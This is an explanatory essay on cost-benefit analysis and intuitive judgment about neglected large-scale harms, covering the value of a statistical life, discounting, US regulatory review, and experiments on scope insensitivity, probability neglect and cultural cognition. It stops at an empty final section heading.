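# Cost-Benefit Analysis and Intuitive Judgment in Deciding About Neglected Large-Scale Harms

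## How cost-benefit analysis works and why it is disputed

Cost-benefit analysis is a method of judging a policy by comparing its total expected gains with its total expected losses, measured in money where possible. Governments use it for dams, roads, pollution limits and safety standards, and US presidents have required some version of it for major regulations since 1981. Much of the argument about it concerns harms that people easily overlook, such as pollution that slightly shortens many lives, a cancer that appears decades after the exposure, or a disaster that is unlikely in any given year.

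Supporters of cost-benefit analysis hold that people judge neglected large-scale harms badly when they rely on intuition, and that calculating costs and benefits gives these harms their proper weight. Critics reply that the analysis requires putting a price on lives and discounting future costs and benefits, and that both steps distort what people value.

### One rule, worked through

Suppose a government is considering a limit on a common pollutant that would lower the risk of dying in the coming year by 1 in 1,000,000 for each of 200 million people. No individual would notice the difference, but the expected number of deaths across the population would fall by 200,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 200. This figure is a statistical average, so the true number might be 185 or 220. Nobody could ever say whose deaths the limit had prevented, and economists call the lives saved in this way statistical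 lives.

To compare the 200 deaths with a cost in dollars, the analyst has to express them in dollars too, which is called monetization. The usual measure is willingness to pay, the most a person would give up to obtain a benefit or avoid a risk. If each of the 200 million people would pay $10 for this reduction, together they would pay $2 billion to prevent 200 deaths, or $10 million per death. That figure is the value of a statistical life (VSL), the total a group would pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death.

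The name misleads people. A VSL of $10 million does not mean that anyone would agree to die for $10 million, or that a court would set that sum on a particular victim. It is $10 divided by one in a million. Heinzerling and Ackerman (2002), in *Pricing the Priceless*, one of the best-known attacks on the method, do the same division with the official figure of their day, in which $6.30 per one-in-a-million risk became $6.3 million per life. (Economists infer the small payments from surveys or from the extra wages that dangerous jobs carry.)

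If the limit costs $1.2 billion, its $2 billion in benefits exceed the cost by $800 million, so it passes the cost-benefit test.

Now change one thing. The pollutant causes a slow disease, so the cost still falls today but the 200 deaths it prevents would have come 20 years from now. Analysts convert a later benefit into its present value, the sum that would be worth the same today, with the formula

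PV = B / (1 + r)^t

where B is the benefit, t the number of years until it arrives, and r the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which future costs and benefits shrink when compared with present ones. One rationale is investment: $1.35 billion put aside now at 2% a year grows to about $2 billion in 20 years. With B at $2 billion and t at 20, the results are these.

| Discount rate | Present value of the benefit | Less the $1.2 billion cost | Verdict |
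|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1.35 billion | +$0.15 billion | passes |
| 3% | $1.11 billion | −$0.09 billion | fails |
| 7% | $0.52 billion | −$0.68 billion | fails badly |

The limit passes at discount rates below about 2.6% and fails at higher ones. Only the discount rate differs between the rows, and economists disagree about which rate to use. For the limit to pass at 7%, the VSL would have to be about $23 million instead of $10 million. Longer delays make the effect much larger. If the deaths were a century away, the $2 billion would be worth roughly $276 million at 2% and $2.3 million at 7%.

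Heinzerling and Ackerman also object to the date from which benefits are discounted. They point out that the White House budget office told agencies to discount from the date of the avoided death, even where the risk itself falls much earlier. If the VSL really prices a reduction in risk, they argue, then people receive the benefit on the day the risk drops, and the delay before anyone would have died should not matter. On that reading, the invented limit passes at any discount rate. The argument is not decisive, because a person might well pay less today to avoid a risk of dying in 20 years than to avoid the same risk this year, and discounting could be a crude way of allowing for that. But the objection does show that an analyst who takes the $10 from people facing immediate dangers and applies it to a slow disease is assuming something about how those people feel about delay.

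Cost-benefit analysis treats improbable disasters the same way as thinly spread risks. Another measure might remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident that would kill 2 million people. The expected number of deaths prevented is again 200, and at the same VSL the benefit is again $2 billion. But the government would most likely spend $1.2 billion with no visible result. The estimated benefit also depends heavily on a probability that may be little better than a guess. If the true chance were 1 in 100,000, the benefit would be $200 million, far less than the cost.

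Real analyses have the same structure but more entries. Janet McCabe, a former US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) official who helped write air pollution rules in the 2010s, cites the carbon standards for power plants that the agency was developing in 2024. The EPA estimated that the standards would cost industry $0.98 billion a year and produce $6.3 billion a year in health benefits. Those benefits included about 1,200 fewer premature deaths, 870 fewer hospital and emergency visits, 360,000 fewer cases of asthma symptoms and 57,000 fewer lost days of work.

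### Winners who could pay the losers

The standard justification for treating a surplus of dollars as a reason to act is the compensation test, which economists also call the Kaldor–Hicks test after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. A policy passes if the people who gain from it could compensate those who lose and still come out ahead. In the undelayed version of the invented limit, the $1.2 billion cost comes to $6 for each of the 200 million beneficiaries. The safer air is worth $10 to each of them, so they could each pay $6 to cover the cost and still be $4 better off, leaving nobody worse off.

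The test requires only that those who gain could compensate those who lose, not that they do so. If the whole cost fell on 20,000 workers, each would lose $60,000, and the limit would still pass by $800 million. Joseph Cordes, an economist who reviewed the government's draft guidance on regulatory analysis in 2023, writes in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026) that in the standard sum, a dollar of benefit or cost is assumed to have the same weight whoever receives or bears it.

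One remedy is to weight the dollars, so that a gain to a poor household counts for more than an equal gain to a rich one. The 2023 draft leaned toward this approach. Cordes opposed making weights the main result because a single weighted total mixes whether a rule adds to total wealth with whether its effects are fair. Cordes would have agencies report the unweighted total, show separately who gains and who loses, and leave the weighing to elected officials. Even showing who gains and who loses is hard. Producers may pay directly for a limit on carbon emissions, but their workers can bear some of the cost through lower wages and their customers through higher prices.

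Cost-benefit analysis is least suited to rules that mainly move money between people, because the gain and the loss cancel in an unweighted sum. Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center want tax and transfer rules fully exempt from the White House's cost-benefit requirement, according to Speck (2026), in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*.

### Other ways of deciding

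Cost-effectiveness analysis stops before putting a price on a life. An analyst would report that the undelayed limit costs $1.2 billion and prevents 200 deaths, or $6 million per death prevented, and would compare that with other ways of preventing deaths. The drawback is that analysts cannot tell from this ratio alone whether $6 million is too much. The method is also harder to apply when a rule prevents deaths, asthma attacks and lost school days, because someone has to decide how many asthma attacks equal a death.

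Precautionary rules vary, but under the stronger ones a regulator acts against a possible serious harm without waiting for proof or having to show that the benefits exceed the costs. The choice between 2% and 7% would then make no difference to the pollution limit. Such a rule suits people who distrust the estimates, but it gives less guidance on how strict the protective measure should be, or on what to do when the measure creates its own dangers.

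An official or a voter using unaided judgment looks at the facts and decides what seems right, but the same facts can seem quite different depending on how someone presents them. For the invented limit, a risk of one in a million and two hundred deaths are the same quantity, but the first sounds negligible and the second sounds like a calamity.

Heinzerling and Ackerman, however, defend intuition. They observe that people do not work out costs and benefits each morning before going to work or washing the dishes. If people did, they would far too often end up doing nothing. They rely instead on long-run goals, commitments and habits, and Heinzerling and Ackerman suggest that a society pursuing a clean environment may sensibly do the same. This is a good argument against reopening a settled goal at every step, but it is weaker as a guide to choosing the goal, since someone has to decide what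 concentration of a pollutant counts as "clean", and stricter limits generally cost more.

They also give a case where the intuitive response seems to reflect a real difference between risks. A day of downhill skiing, a day of construction work and about 20 litres of drinking water at the old US arsenic limit each carry a risk of death somewhat below one in a million. Most people nonetheless think the government has more business dealing with the water, because skiers choose their risk and nobody consented to the arsenic. An analyst who applies one VSL to all three ignores that distinction. Measuring willingness to pay separately for each kind of risk might capture part of it, though it is doubtful that willingness to pay can measure a view about consent.

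### The American system of review

Most of this dispute has taken place in the United States. In Executive Order 12291, signed in 1981, President Ronald Reagan told agencies not to regulate unless the potential benefits to society outweighed the potential costs, and to choose objectives that maximized the net benefit. The order applied unless a law expressly prohibited such a test. One commentator complained at the time, in an article now on the Cato Institute's website, that the order did not explain how agencies were to apply the test when they could not quantify many of the effects.

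President Bill Clinton replaced it in 1993 with Executive Order 12866, which remains in force. The new order requires that benefits "justify" costs, which is looser than requiring that they "outweigh" costs. Agencies must also consider fairness, the distribution of gains and losses, and effects that are hard to quantify. An agency could therefore adopt the delayed pollution limit even at a 7% discount rate if it gave good reasons to think the benefits missing from the total were large enough.

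The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office, reviews the more important rules before agencies issue them. According to the Center for Effective Government, OIRA decides which rules are significant and has 90 days to review them, with one possible 30-day extension. Rules that affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, the threshold in OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026), need the fullest analysis. The agency reports the costs and benefits it expects in a regulatory impact analysis. Agencies follow Circular A-4 when preparing one, and the 2003 version applies again after the government withdrew a 2023 revision.

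Congress ultimately decides what agencies may weigh. The Supreme Court held in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001) that the Clean Air Act bars the EPA from considering costs when it sets national air quality standards. The agency still estimates the costs and benefits of those standards, but it may not use the estimates to choose them. Elsewhere the law has moved towards cost-benefit analysis, and *Congress and the Stability of the Cost-Benefit Analysis Consensus* (Cecot, 2020) describes courts that increasingly expect agencies to assess at least some costs and benefits.

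Since 2025 the system has been much less stable than its formal requirements suggest. The second Trump administration left the Clinton order in place but told agencies to repeal ten rules for each new one and to offset the new rule's costs with the savings. Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026), in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, object that this compares a rule's costs with cost savings instead of with its benefits. In January 2026 the EPA declined to quantify or monetize the health benefits of a rule on gas turbine emissions, citing the uncertainty of its estimates.

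That decision is awkward for the older critics. Heinzerling and Ackerman had complained in 2002 that pricing health made very doubtful numbers look precise, and the EPA gave a similar reason in 2026. But no longer pricing lives does not help protect them if everything weighed against them is still priced. McCabe expects more pollution, because officials will now see a dollar figure for industry's costs and only a verbal description of the illnesses.

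### What the evidence has to settle

Arguments about cost-benefit analysis often mix questions that need different kinds of evidence. Experiments can test whether people misjudge harms. If volunteers would pay about the same to prevent 200 deaths as to prevent 20,000, their unaided judgment is faulty, or at least the way researchers are measuring it is.

That would not show that analysis corrects the mistake. An official who reads that a rule has net benefits of $800 million might think harder about the 200 deaths, ignore the figure, or trust it far too much. Only studies of people who receive such figures can show which of these happens.

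Analysts can check the figures by comparing predictions with what happened after rules took effect. Errors of ordinary size can change whether a rule appears worthwhile. If the undelayed limit prevented 100 deaths instead of 200, its benefit would be $1 billion, which is less than its cost, even though the rule had looked comfortably worthwhile.

Accurate figures may also have no effect on the decision. The Congressional Research Service explains in *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Federal Agency Rulemaking* (2024) that agencies typically consider statutes and the administration's priorities as well as the analysis. Fraas and colleagues, who want more analysis, concede that administrations of both parties have pushed through favoured rules without adequate analysis. Researchers can seldom easily tell whether an analysis made a difference, because they have to establish what the agency would have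 done without it.

The hardest question is whether the method leaves out or misprices what matters. Researchers can answer part of it by testing whether people's stated willingness to pay is stable and responds to the size of the risk. But no experiment can show whether a death in 20 years should count for less than a death today, or whether 20,000 workers should lose $60,000 each to make 200 million people very slightly safer.

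## Experiments on how people judge large harms and small probabilities

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Exxon expected the government to base part of its damages claim on surveys asking people what they would pay to protect wildlife, including wildlife they would never see. The company hired economists at the Research Triangle Institute in North Carolina to find out whether such surveys work. One of their experiments became the standard demonstration of scope insensitivity, the tendency to value preventing a harm almost the same whether it is small or many times larger.

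### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, gave a questionnaire to 1,205 shoppers at two malls in suburban Atlanta. It described migrating waterfowl that die after landing in ponds of waste oil, and asked what the shopper's household would pay, through higher prices, for nets to cover the ponds. Each shopper read one of three versions, which differed only in whether the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year.

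| Birds saved each year | Answers analysed | Mean payment | Median payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 288 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | 286 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | 281 | $88 | $25 |

The small differences between the means could easily be due to chance. The average offer per bird fell from 4 cents to less than a twentieth of a cent. The team also asked 1,607 other shoppers about limiting the damage from oil spills, and found they would pay no more for a programme covering all spills than for one covering only small spills.

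Exxon had an obvious interest in this result. Kevin Boyle, one of the economists, wrote in 2010 that the company had given the team no guidance on what to study. In the same edition, William Desvousges thanked Exxon staff for "invaluable guidance and comments". But he also recalled expecting the survey to pass the test easily. The team threw out 29% of the answers to the bird questionnaire, mostly because shoppers named no figure or entered zero as a protest. Other ways of cleaning the data led to the same conclusion.

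Boyle raises a better objection, that each shopper saw only one number and few people know whether 2,000 dead ducks is a lot. Buyers in a shop, by contrast, can compare a small packet with a large one. Boyle cites later work in which respondents chose between several levels of protection and reacted more to the quantity. But that kind of survey may also exaggerate what people would actually pay.

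The insensitivity does appear elsewhere. An online essay, *Scope Insensitivity*, cites a survey in which residents of four western US states would pay only 28% more to protect 57 wilderness areas than to protect one. These results are awkward for both sides of the dispute over cost-benefit analysis, because unaided judgment looks insensitive to numbers and economists take some of their prices from surveys that show the same problem.

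### Saving the same lives in a larger disaster

Perhaps people in Atlanta simply do not care much about ducks. Human lives are a harder test, and the psychologist Paul Slovic has spent much of his career on it. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, start from research on the senses, where adding one lamp to a dark room makes more difference than adding it to a bright one. Researchers often describe this with the formula

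ψ = kφ^β

where φ is the actual size of a stimulus, ψ is how large it seems, k is a constant and β is usually below 1. In an earlier study of how people perceive deaths in wars, Slovic and others estimated β at 0.32. At that value, a war with ten times as many deaths seems only about twice as large. When they presented the same totals as deaths per day, β rose to 0.99 and the insensitivity all but disappeared.

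Fetherstonhaugh's team then asked 54 students to imagine that they were officials of a small country choosing between aid programmes. Two of the programmes would supply clean water to Rwandan refugees, and each would save 4,500 lives. One served a camp of 11,000 people and the other a camp of 250,000. The students first compared each water programme with a roads programme and a jobs programme, rather than with each other, on a scale from −6 to +6. The programme for the small camp scored 0.45 on average and the one for the large camp −0.20. When asked directly at the end, 44% said it was better to save the lives in the smaller camp, 42% had no preference, and 14% chose the larger camp.

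In a second experiment, 162 students rated the benefit of sending a water-purification plane that could keep about 1,500 people alive in either a small or a large camp. The plane might raise the share of clean-water needs met from 5% to 50% in the small camp, but only from 5% to 7% in the large one. The students rated the plane as more beneficial in the small camp. Slovic and his colleagues call this effect psychophysical numbing, also known as psychic numbing.

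Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated the two experiments with 4,799 people in the United States and Britain, and only the second result held up. In all three repeats of the first experiment, people preferred to help the larger camp, the opposite of the original result. Both repeats of the second reproduced the numbing, which was slightly stronger than the original in one and less than half as strong in the other.

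The wording may explain some of the difference. The second experiment stated the percentages and asked about the benefit of sending the plane "to this camp". A participant could take that literally and call 45 percentage points a large benefit to a camp and 2 points a small one, while still thinking that 1,500 lives are worth the same anywhere.

Slovic and others have also argued for a stronger effect, compassion fade, in which people feel and give less as the number of victims grows. The refugee experiments cannot show this, because the number of lives saved stayed the same.

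### A small chance of something dreadful

Probability neglect means reacting to how bad an outcome would be while giving little weight to how likely it is. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who thinks regulators should weigh probability better than the public does, relies heavily on an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. They asked people to imagine being about to take part in a study with some chance of a bad outcome, and to say what they would pay to get out of it. The bad outcome was losing $20 for some people and a short, painful but harmless electric shock for others. The median answers were as follows.

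| Bad outcome | To avoid a 1% chance | To avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

If avoiding a nearly certain electric shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1% chance of one should be worth about 10 cents. People offered about $7, or 70 times that. They also overpaid to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, but they offered only about $1, which is five times the expected loss of 20 cents.

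Later tests give mixed support. Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, ran a revised version of the shock experiment and found no significant difference between what people would pay to avoid a 1% chance of a shock and what they would pay to avoid a certain one. But a companion experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee did not replicate. In the original, 40 people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. 35% chose the kiss when the prize was certain and 70% when they had only a 1% chance of getting it, which suggested that emotion matters more when the probability is low. Many Labs 2, a large multi-laboratory project, repeated this with 7,218 people, and 51% chose the kiss when the prize was certain and 47% when it was unlikely, a small difference in the opposite direction. That is the only replication listed in FORRT's *Money,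 Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an online atlas of repeated studies, so the entry includes no test of the shock experiment on that scale.

Sunstein also ran an experiment based on a decision the EPA then faced about arsenic in drinking water. Eighty-three law students at the University of Chicago said what they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk of either 1 in 1,000,000 or 1 in 100,000. In half of the versions, students read only that the disease was cancer, while in the others they read that it was "very gruesome and intensely painful" and ate away at the internal organs. Zeckhauser and Sunstein later repeated the experiment with 67 students at Harvard Law School. The mean answers, rounded to the nearest dollar, were as follows.

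| Risk eliminated | Chicago, plain | Chicago, vivid | Harvard, plain | Harvard, vivid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $71 | $133 | $59 | $211 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $194 | $241 | $241 | $250 |
| Larger risk ÷ smaller risk | 2.7 | 1.8 | 4.1 | 1.2 |

A tenfold difference in risk should produce roughly a tenfold difference in payment, but no column comes close to that. As a result, dividing payment by risk, as in calculating a VSL, gives different values per cancer at different levels of risk. The payments from Chicago students who read the plain description imply a value of $71 million per expected cancer when the risk was 1 in 1,000,000 and $19 million when it was 1 in 100,000.

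The further claim that vivid description makes people ignore probability has weaker support. In Chicago, the difference between the plain and vivid groups was not statistically significant. It also depends on comparing percentage increases. In dollars, the larger risk raised the average payment by $123 in the plain version and $108 in the vivid one. The Harvard results fit the claim much better, but each group there had only 13 to 20 students.

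The answer sheet may also have caused at least some of the lack of sensitivity. Its highest option was "$800 or more", so a student who would pay $100 to remove the smaller risk could not offer $1,000 to remove the larger one.

People react weakly to differences between small probabilities even in studies that don't rely on law students or emotion. Sunstein cites a study by Howard Kunreuther and others in which people would pay about the same for insurance whether the risk was 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000,000 or 1 in 10,000,000. Boyle's objection could also be raised here, because each person saw only one risk. But in a British study, people who could compare risks of serious injury would pay only 20% more for a reduction of 12 in 100,000 than for one of 4 in 100,000. Visual aids and familiar comparisons do help people tell small probabilities apart.

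### What comes easily to mind

When people do not know a probability, they often judge it by how easily examples come to mind, which is called the availability heuristic. *The Availability Heuristic, Intuitive Cost-Benefit Analysis, and Climate Change* (Sunstein, 2005) describes an experiment in which participants read that an invented disease, Hyposcenia-B, was spreading on their campus. One group read about symptoms that were easy to picture, such as muscle aches and severe headaches, while the other read about vague symptoms, including an inflamed liver and a malfunctioning nervous system. Everyone imagined having the disease for three weeks, wrote a description of it, and then rated their chance of catching it on a ten-point scale. The group with the easily pictured symptoms rated their chance much higher, although the symptoms gave no information about how likely they were to catch the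 disease.

Insurance purchases follow a similar pattern outside the laboratory. Sunstein, citing Slovic, reports that people on flood plains are far less likely to buy flood insurance if there has been no recent flood. After an earthquake, the share of people with earthquake insurance jumps and then steadily declines.

The jump in insurance purchases after an earthquake may be sensible, because residents can learn from it about the risk where they live, and Sunstein accepts that past events are often the best available guide. The later decline is harder to defend, because residents who had learned that their town was dangerous would have no obvious reason to think it safer each year, though some may have tired of paying the premiums.

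### Too much attention and too little

People exaggerate some small risks, as in the shock experiment, but ignore others. Sunstein describes insurance experiments in which people split into two groups. Below some threshold of probability, they treat the risk as zero and offer little or nothing for insurance, and above it they offer far more than the expected loss. In another study, researchers told people that the chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, or 1 in 4 million, and 90% said they would not wear a seat belt. Over 40,000 trips, the chance adds up to about 1 in 100.

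Treating a tiny risk as zero may be reasonable for one person with other things to think about, but it is a bad rule for a government because a risk that small can mean hundreds of deaths across a population, as in the example of the hypothetical pollution limit.

Whether a risk gets too much attention or too little seems to depend on how easily people can picture it and whom they can blame. Peter Sandman and others compared reactions to radiation from nuclear waste and from radon, a natural gas that collects in basements. Even when the stated risks were identical, people reported a much greater threat from the waste and were more willing to act against it. The difference was about as large as the effect of making the risk 4,000 times greater. Some of this may be a considered objection to companies that impose risks on others, and Zeckhauser and Sunstein acknowledge that people could be demanding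 compensation for their outrage. But neither explanation can account for people's willingness to pay more for flight insurance against terrorism than for flight insurance against all causes, which includes terrorism.

By contrast, people can remember no examples of a harm that has never happened. Sunstein argues that this makes them slow to act on climate change and other distant catastrophes, unless an event such as a hurricane makes the danger easy to picture. He is extrapolating from experiments on familiar risks, and he is puzzled that Europeans had been so willing to act on climate change without such an event. However, he also cites research finding that Americans' worries about a risk usually follow real changes in it, with exceptions such as the sudden alarm over herpes and teenage suicide in the 1970s and 1980s.

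### Imaginary payments and real votes

Most of these experiments asked about hypothetical payments, which people tend to overstate. Boyle cites a review of 28 studies that compared hypothetical payments with real ones, in which the median overstatement was 35%. The form of the question can have a much larger effect. In the oil-spill experiment by Desvousges and colleagues, 34% of the people asked whether they would pay $1,000 said yes, but only 3% of those asked to name their own amount gave $1,000 or more.

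A flat response to the number of birds is also hard to interpret. The shoppers may have been unable to grasp 200,000 birds, or they may have been expressing approval of wildlife protection and considered $25 a decent contribution, and the figures would be the same either way. Nor can the surveys show how people behave once they have experience and can compare prices. Sunstein notes that car prices do reflect differences in the risk of serious accidents, perhaps because a minority of careful buyers is enough to move a market.

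Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), compared US presidential election results with federal spending on natural disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending after a disaster, but not for spending on preparedness beforehand. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness avoided about $15 of future damage.

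That ratio comes from observed spending and damage, so it is less certain than a result from a controlled trial would be. The voting pattern also does not prove that people undervalue prevention, since many voters may never have heard of the preparedness spending, whereas a relief payment is hard to miss. Whether voters undervalue preparedness or do not know about it, a president seeking votes has the same incentive to favor relief.

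## The argument that formal analysis corrects errors of judgment

Economists usually defend cost-benefit analysis as a way of preventing waste. In *Cognition and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2000), Sunstein offered what he considered a better defence, based on experiments of the kind just described. He argued that people make predictable mistakes about risk, both alone and in groups, and that the steps of an analysis counteract them. One can find this persuasive without accepting that willingness to pay should settle every public question. Sunstein thought that people with different moral theories could support the practice for their own reasons, and called this an "incompletely theorized agreement".

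### Six errors and their remedies

Availability is the simplest case. Almost anyone can recall a plane crash, but nobody can recall a victim of the invented pollutant. Analysts estimate each risk from sources such as death records and exposure measurements instead of memory, so they count the pollutant's 200 deaths even if none made the news.

The problem gets worse when people rely on one another. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, describe how alarm about a risk can grow without new evidence. Suppose one resident says a chemical is making people ill. A neighbour who knows nothing about it believes the resident and repeats the claim. A third person hears it from both and finds it more believable, although there is still only one piece of evidence. Others have doubts but keep quiet for fear of seeming callous, and every repetition makes the danger easier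 to call to mind. Analysts can interrupt this process by checking the original evidence. Kuran and Sunstein also wanted to give civil servants more protection from public pressure and to set up a scientific database that anyone could easily consult.

People also tend to see the benefits of a measure and overlook its costs. Similarly, people who consider a technology dangerous tend to think it useless as well, although there is little reason to expect danger and uselessness to go together. An analyst has to list both costs and benefits before adding anything up.

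That list should include side effects. If factories met the pollution limit by switching to a substitute that killed 90 people, the limit would prevent only 110 deaths on balance. Preventing those deaths is worth $1.1 billion at a VSL of $10 million, so the limit's benefits would no longer exceed its $1.2 billion cost.

Officials who judge each rule in isolation can approve one that costs $50 million per death prevented and reject another that costs $2 million per death prevented, without noticing the inconsistency. They are more likely to notice it if an analyst reports both results in the same units.

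Finally, analysts counter strong emotion by multiplying the size of a harm by its probability. A gruesome description then changes the total only if it changes one of those two numbers. It can still affect how much people say they would pay to avoid the harm, as it did among the Harvard law students.

### Panic and neglect

Each of these errors can hide a harm as easily as exaggerate it. Silence can spread much as alarm does, because someone who hears nobody worrying may conclude that there is nothing to worry about, and an expert who does worry may stay quiet for fear of looking like a crank. Sunstein acknowledged in 2002 that people sometimes treat a real risk as zero. In those cases, an analyst who multiplies the harm by its probability at least gets a number above zero.

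Yet Sunstein's early work is mostly about panic. The article with Kuran opens with alarms over Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, built around a buried chemical dump; Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples; and the crash of a TWA airliner. In his review essay *The Laws of Fear*, Sunstein (2001) concluded that sensible policy will follow "statistical evidence, not ordinary people". According to a critical review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his book *Risk and Reason* attributed some fears of toxic chemicals and pesticides to "mass delusions". Even after Sunstein had applied the availability heuristic to the neglect of climate change, *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) returned to Love Canal and Alar and also discussed shark attacks and terrorism.

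Alarms probably get more emphasis partly because they are easier to study than neglected harms. An alarm leaves headlines, a law and its costs for scholars to examine, while a neglected harm has no such record. Sunstein was also writing about regulation, and most risks that reach a regulator have already attracted attention.

Formal analysis is a limited remedy for neglect because American agencies apply it to the rules they propose. Analysts can check an exaggerated fear once it has led to a proposal, but a harm that worries nobody seldom leads to one, so they seldom assess it. Kuran and Sunstein accept that campaigns built on vivid cases can do good, and such a campaign may prompt the analysis of a neglected harm. Shielding civil servants from public pressure could therefore protect them from false alarms but also make neglect harder to correct.

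### Measuring effects and pricing them

In *On the Cognitive Argument for Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2018), the philosopher Andreas Christiansen accepts only part of Sunstein's argument. Christiansen agrees that people hold false beliefs about the size of risks and overlook some costs, and that this is a good reason to measure a rule's effects, but not to convert those effects into money. An official who learns that the pollutant would kill 200 people and its substitute 90 has corrected both mistakes without putting a price on the deaths.

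How much of Sunstein's case still holds depends on how one defines cost-benefit analysis. Chen (2018) argues in *What's in a Number* that its core is monetization and aggregation rather than quantification. If Chen is right, the part of Sunstein's case that Christiansen accepts supports something closer to cost-effectiveness analysis.

A better reason for putting a price on preventing deaths seems to be that it would correct the error of judging cases in isolation. If officials spend $50 million to prevent one death and refuse to spend $2 million to prevent another, using a single value of a statistical life (VSL) would make them consistent. Christiansen replies that valuing deaths very differently need not be a mistake, because people can do so while choosing sensible means to their ends and treating like cases alike.

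Two hypothetical rules can test this argument. One limits factory emissions that kill people living nearby, and the other sets a safety standard for off-road motorcycles, which kill adults who ride them for fun. Each would prevent 200 deaths.

| | Factory limit | Motorcycle standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $2.4 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Cost per death prevented | $12 million | $8 million |
| Net benefit, valuing every death at $10 million | −$0.4 billion | +$0.4 billion |
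| Net benefit, valuing factory deaths at $15 million and motorcycle deaths at $6 million | +$0.6 billion | −$0.4 billion |

With one price for every death, the government adopts the motorcycle standard and rejects the factory limit. With two prices, it does the reverse and spends $800 million more to prevent the same number of deaths. That is a mistake if its only aim is to prevent as many deaths as possible with the money. But it may also want to stop people from imposing deadly risks on others. Waisman (2026), in *At Risk with No Benefit*, points out that people who breathe a factory's pollution may get nothing worthwhile from the factory, whereas motorcycle riders at least enjoy riding. A government that pays more for this reason makes no error of fact or logic.

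Christiansen's objection succeeds here, but it does not justify every difference in how officials value deaths. Suppose officials valued deaths at $15 million near one factory and $6 million near an identical one, because a television crew had visited only the first town. Few of them would defend this once they saw the two figures together. A reasonable test is whether officials can name the difference that justifies the higher value, and would apply it again in the next case of the same kind. This test requires the cost per death, but not a VSL. Officials could still use prices, since the last row of the table is also a cost-benefit analysis, but anyone who favors prices needs a better argument for them than people's mistakes about risk.

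### Errors or values

In *Fear of Democracy*, a review of Sunstein's *Laws of Fear*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) question whether the public's apparent errors are errors at all. Slovic's experiments supply much of the evidence that Sunstein relies on. The reviewers argue that people judge whether something is dangerous partly by whether treating it as dangerous fits their idea of a good society, a tendency they call cultural cognition. Egalitarians, who object to the inequalities that commerce creates, tend to see industrial pollution as a serious threat. Individualists tend to dismiss it and worry more that gun control will leave them defenceless. This would explain why so many disputes about risk are among members of the public rather than between the public and experts.

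Kahan, in *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation* (2008), reinterprets the supposed biases. After news of a school shooting, egalitarians picture the dead children and become more worried about guns. Individualists picture staff who were legally barred from carrying weapons, and become more worried about gun control. Both groups react to a vivid event, but their values affect which part of it they find vivid. Alarm also spreads much more easily within cultural groups than between them. Even indifference to the numbers can make sense. In one survey, 87% of opponents of more gun control said it would be wrong to stop law-abiding citizens from owning guns for self-protection even if gun control greatly reduced crime, so a better estimate of the reduction would presumably not change their minds.

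If this is right, experts who overrule public fears are overruling values as well as mistakes. In *Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein* (2005), Kahan suggested that this might be the best defence of Sunstein's programme, because technical talk of costs and benefits lets people avoid fighting over whose way of life the law endorses.

In the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016), Kahan recounts Sunstein's reply that cultural cognition, where it produces beliefs about facts, results largely from bounded rationality, the limits on people's time and ability to think things through. Sunstein wrote that officials should respect people's values, but that it is "hardly undemocratic for them to ignore people's errors of fact". In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* (2006), Kahan and Slovic answered that a democracy cannot simply dismiss perceptions rooted in culture, but they conceded that they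 had overstated their position if they had seemed to demand respect for all such perceptions, however mistaken.

Part of this disagreement is testable. If Sunstein is right, people who reason carefully should agree more with the experts and with one another. Kahan's group found instead that the most careful reasoners were the most divided on climate change, fracking and concealed handguns. In one experiment, the group showed people a small table of invented results and asked what it implied. When the table was about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers did better whatever their politics, but when it was about gun control, skill with numbers helped mainly those whose politics favoured the correct answer.

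Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, failed to reproduce that last result when they tested five contentious issues on a large, nationally representative sample of Americans. People were still more accurate when the correct answer suited their politics, but those who were good with numbers were more accurate whether it did or not. A later study, *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy*, also found that numerate people were better at telling two fictitious results apart, but it was inconclusive on whether numeracy changes the influence of prior attitudes. On this evidence, Kahan seems right that values distort people's reading of the facts, and Sunstein seems right that careful reasoning helps.

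The cultural explanation also fits some errors better than others. Americans do not divide along cultural lines over artificial sweeteners or the magnetic fields of power lines, and many neglected harms are more like these than like guns. A person's values may explain why they care about pollution, but it is hard to see what value would lead anyone to care no more about 20,000 deaths than about 200.

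### Analysts' own mistakes

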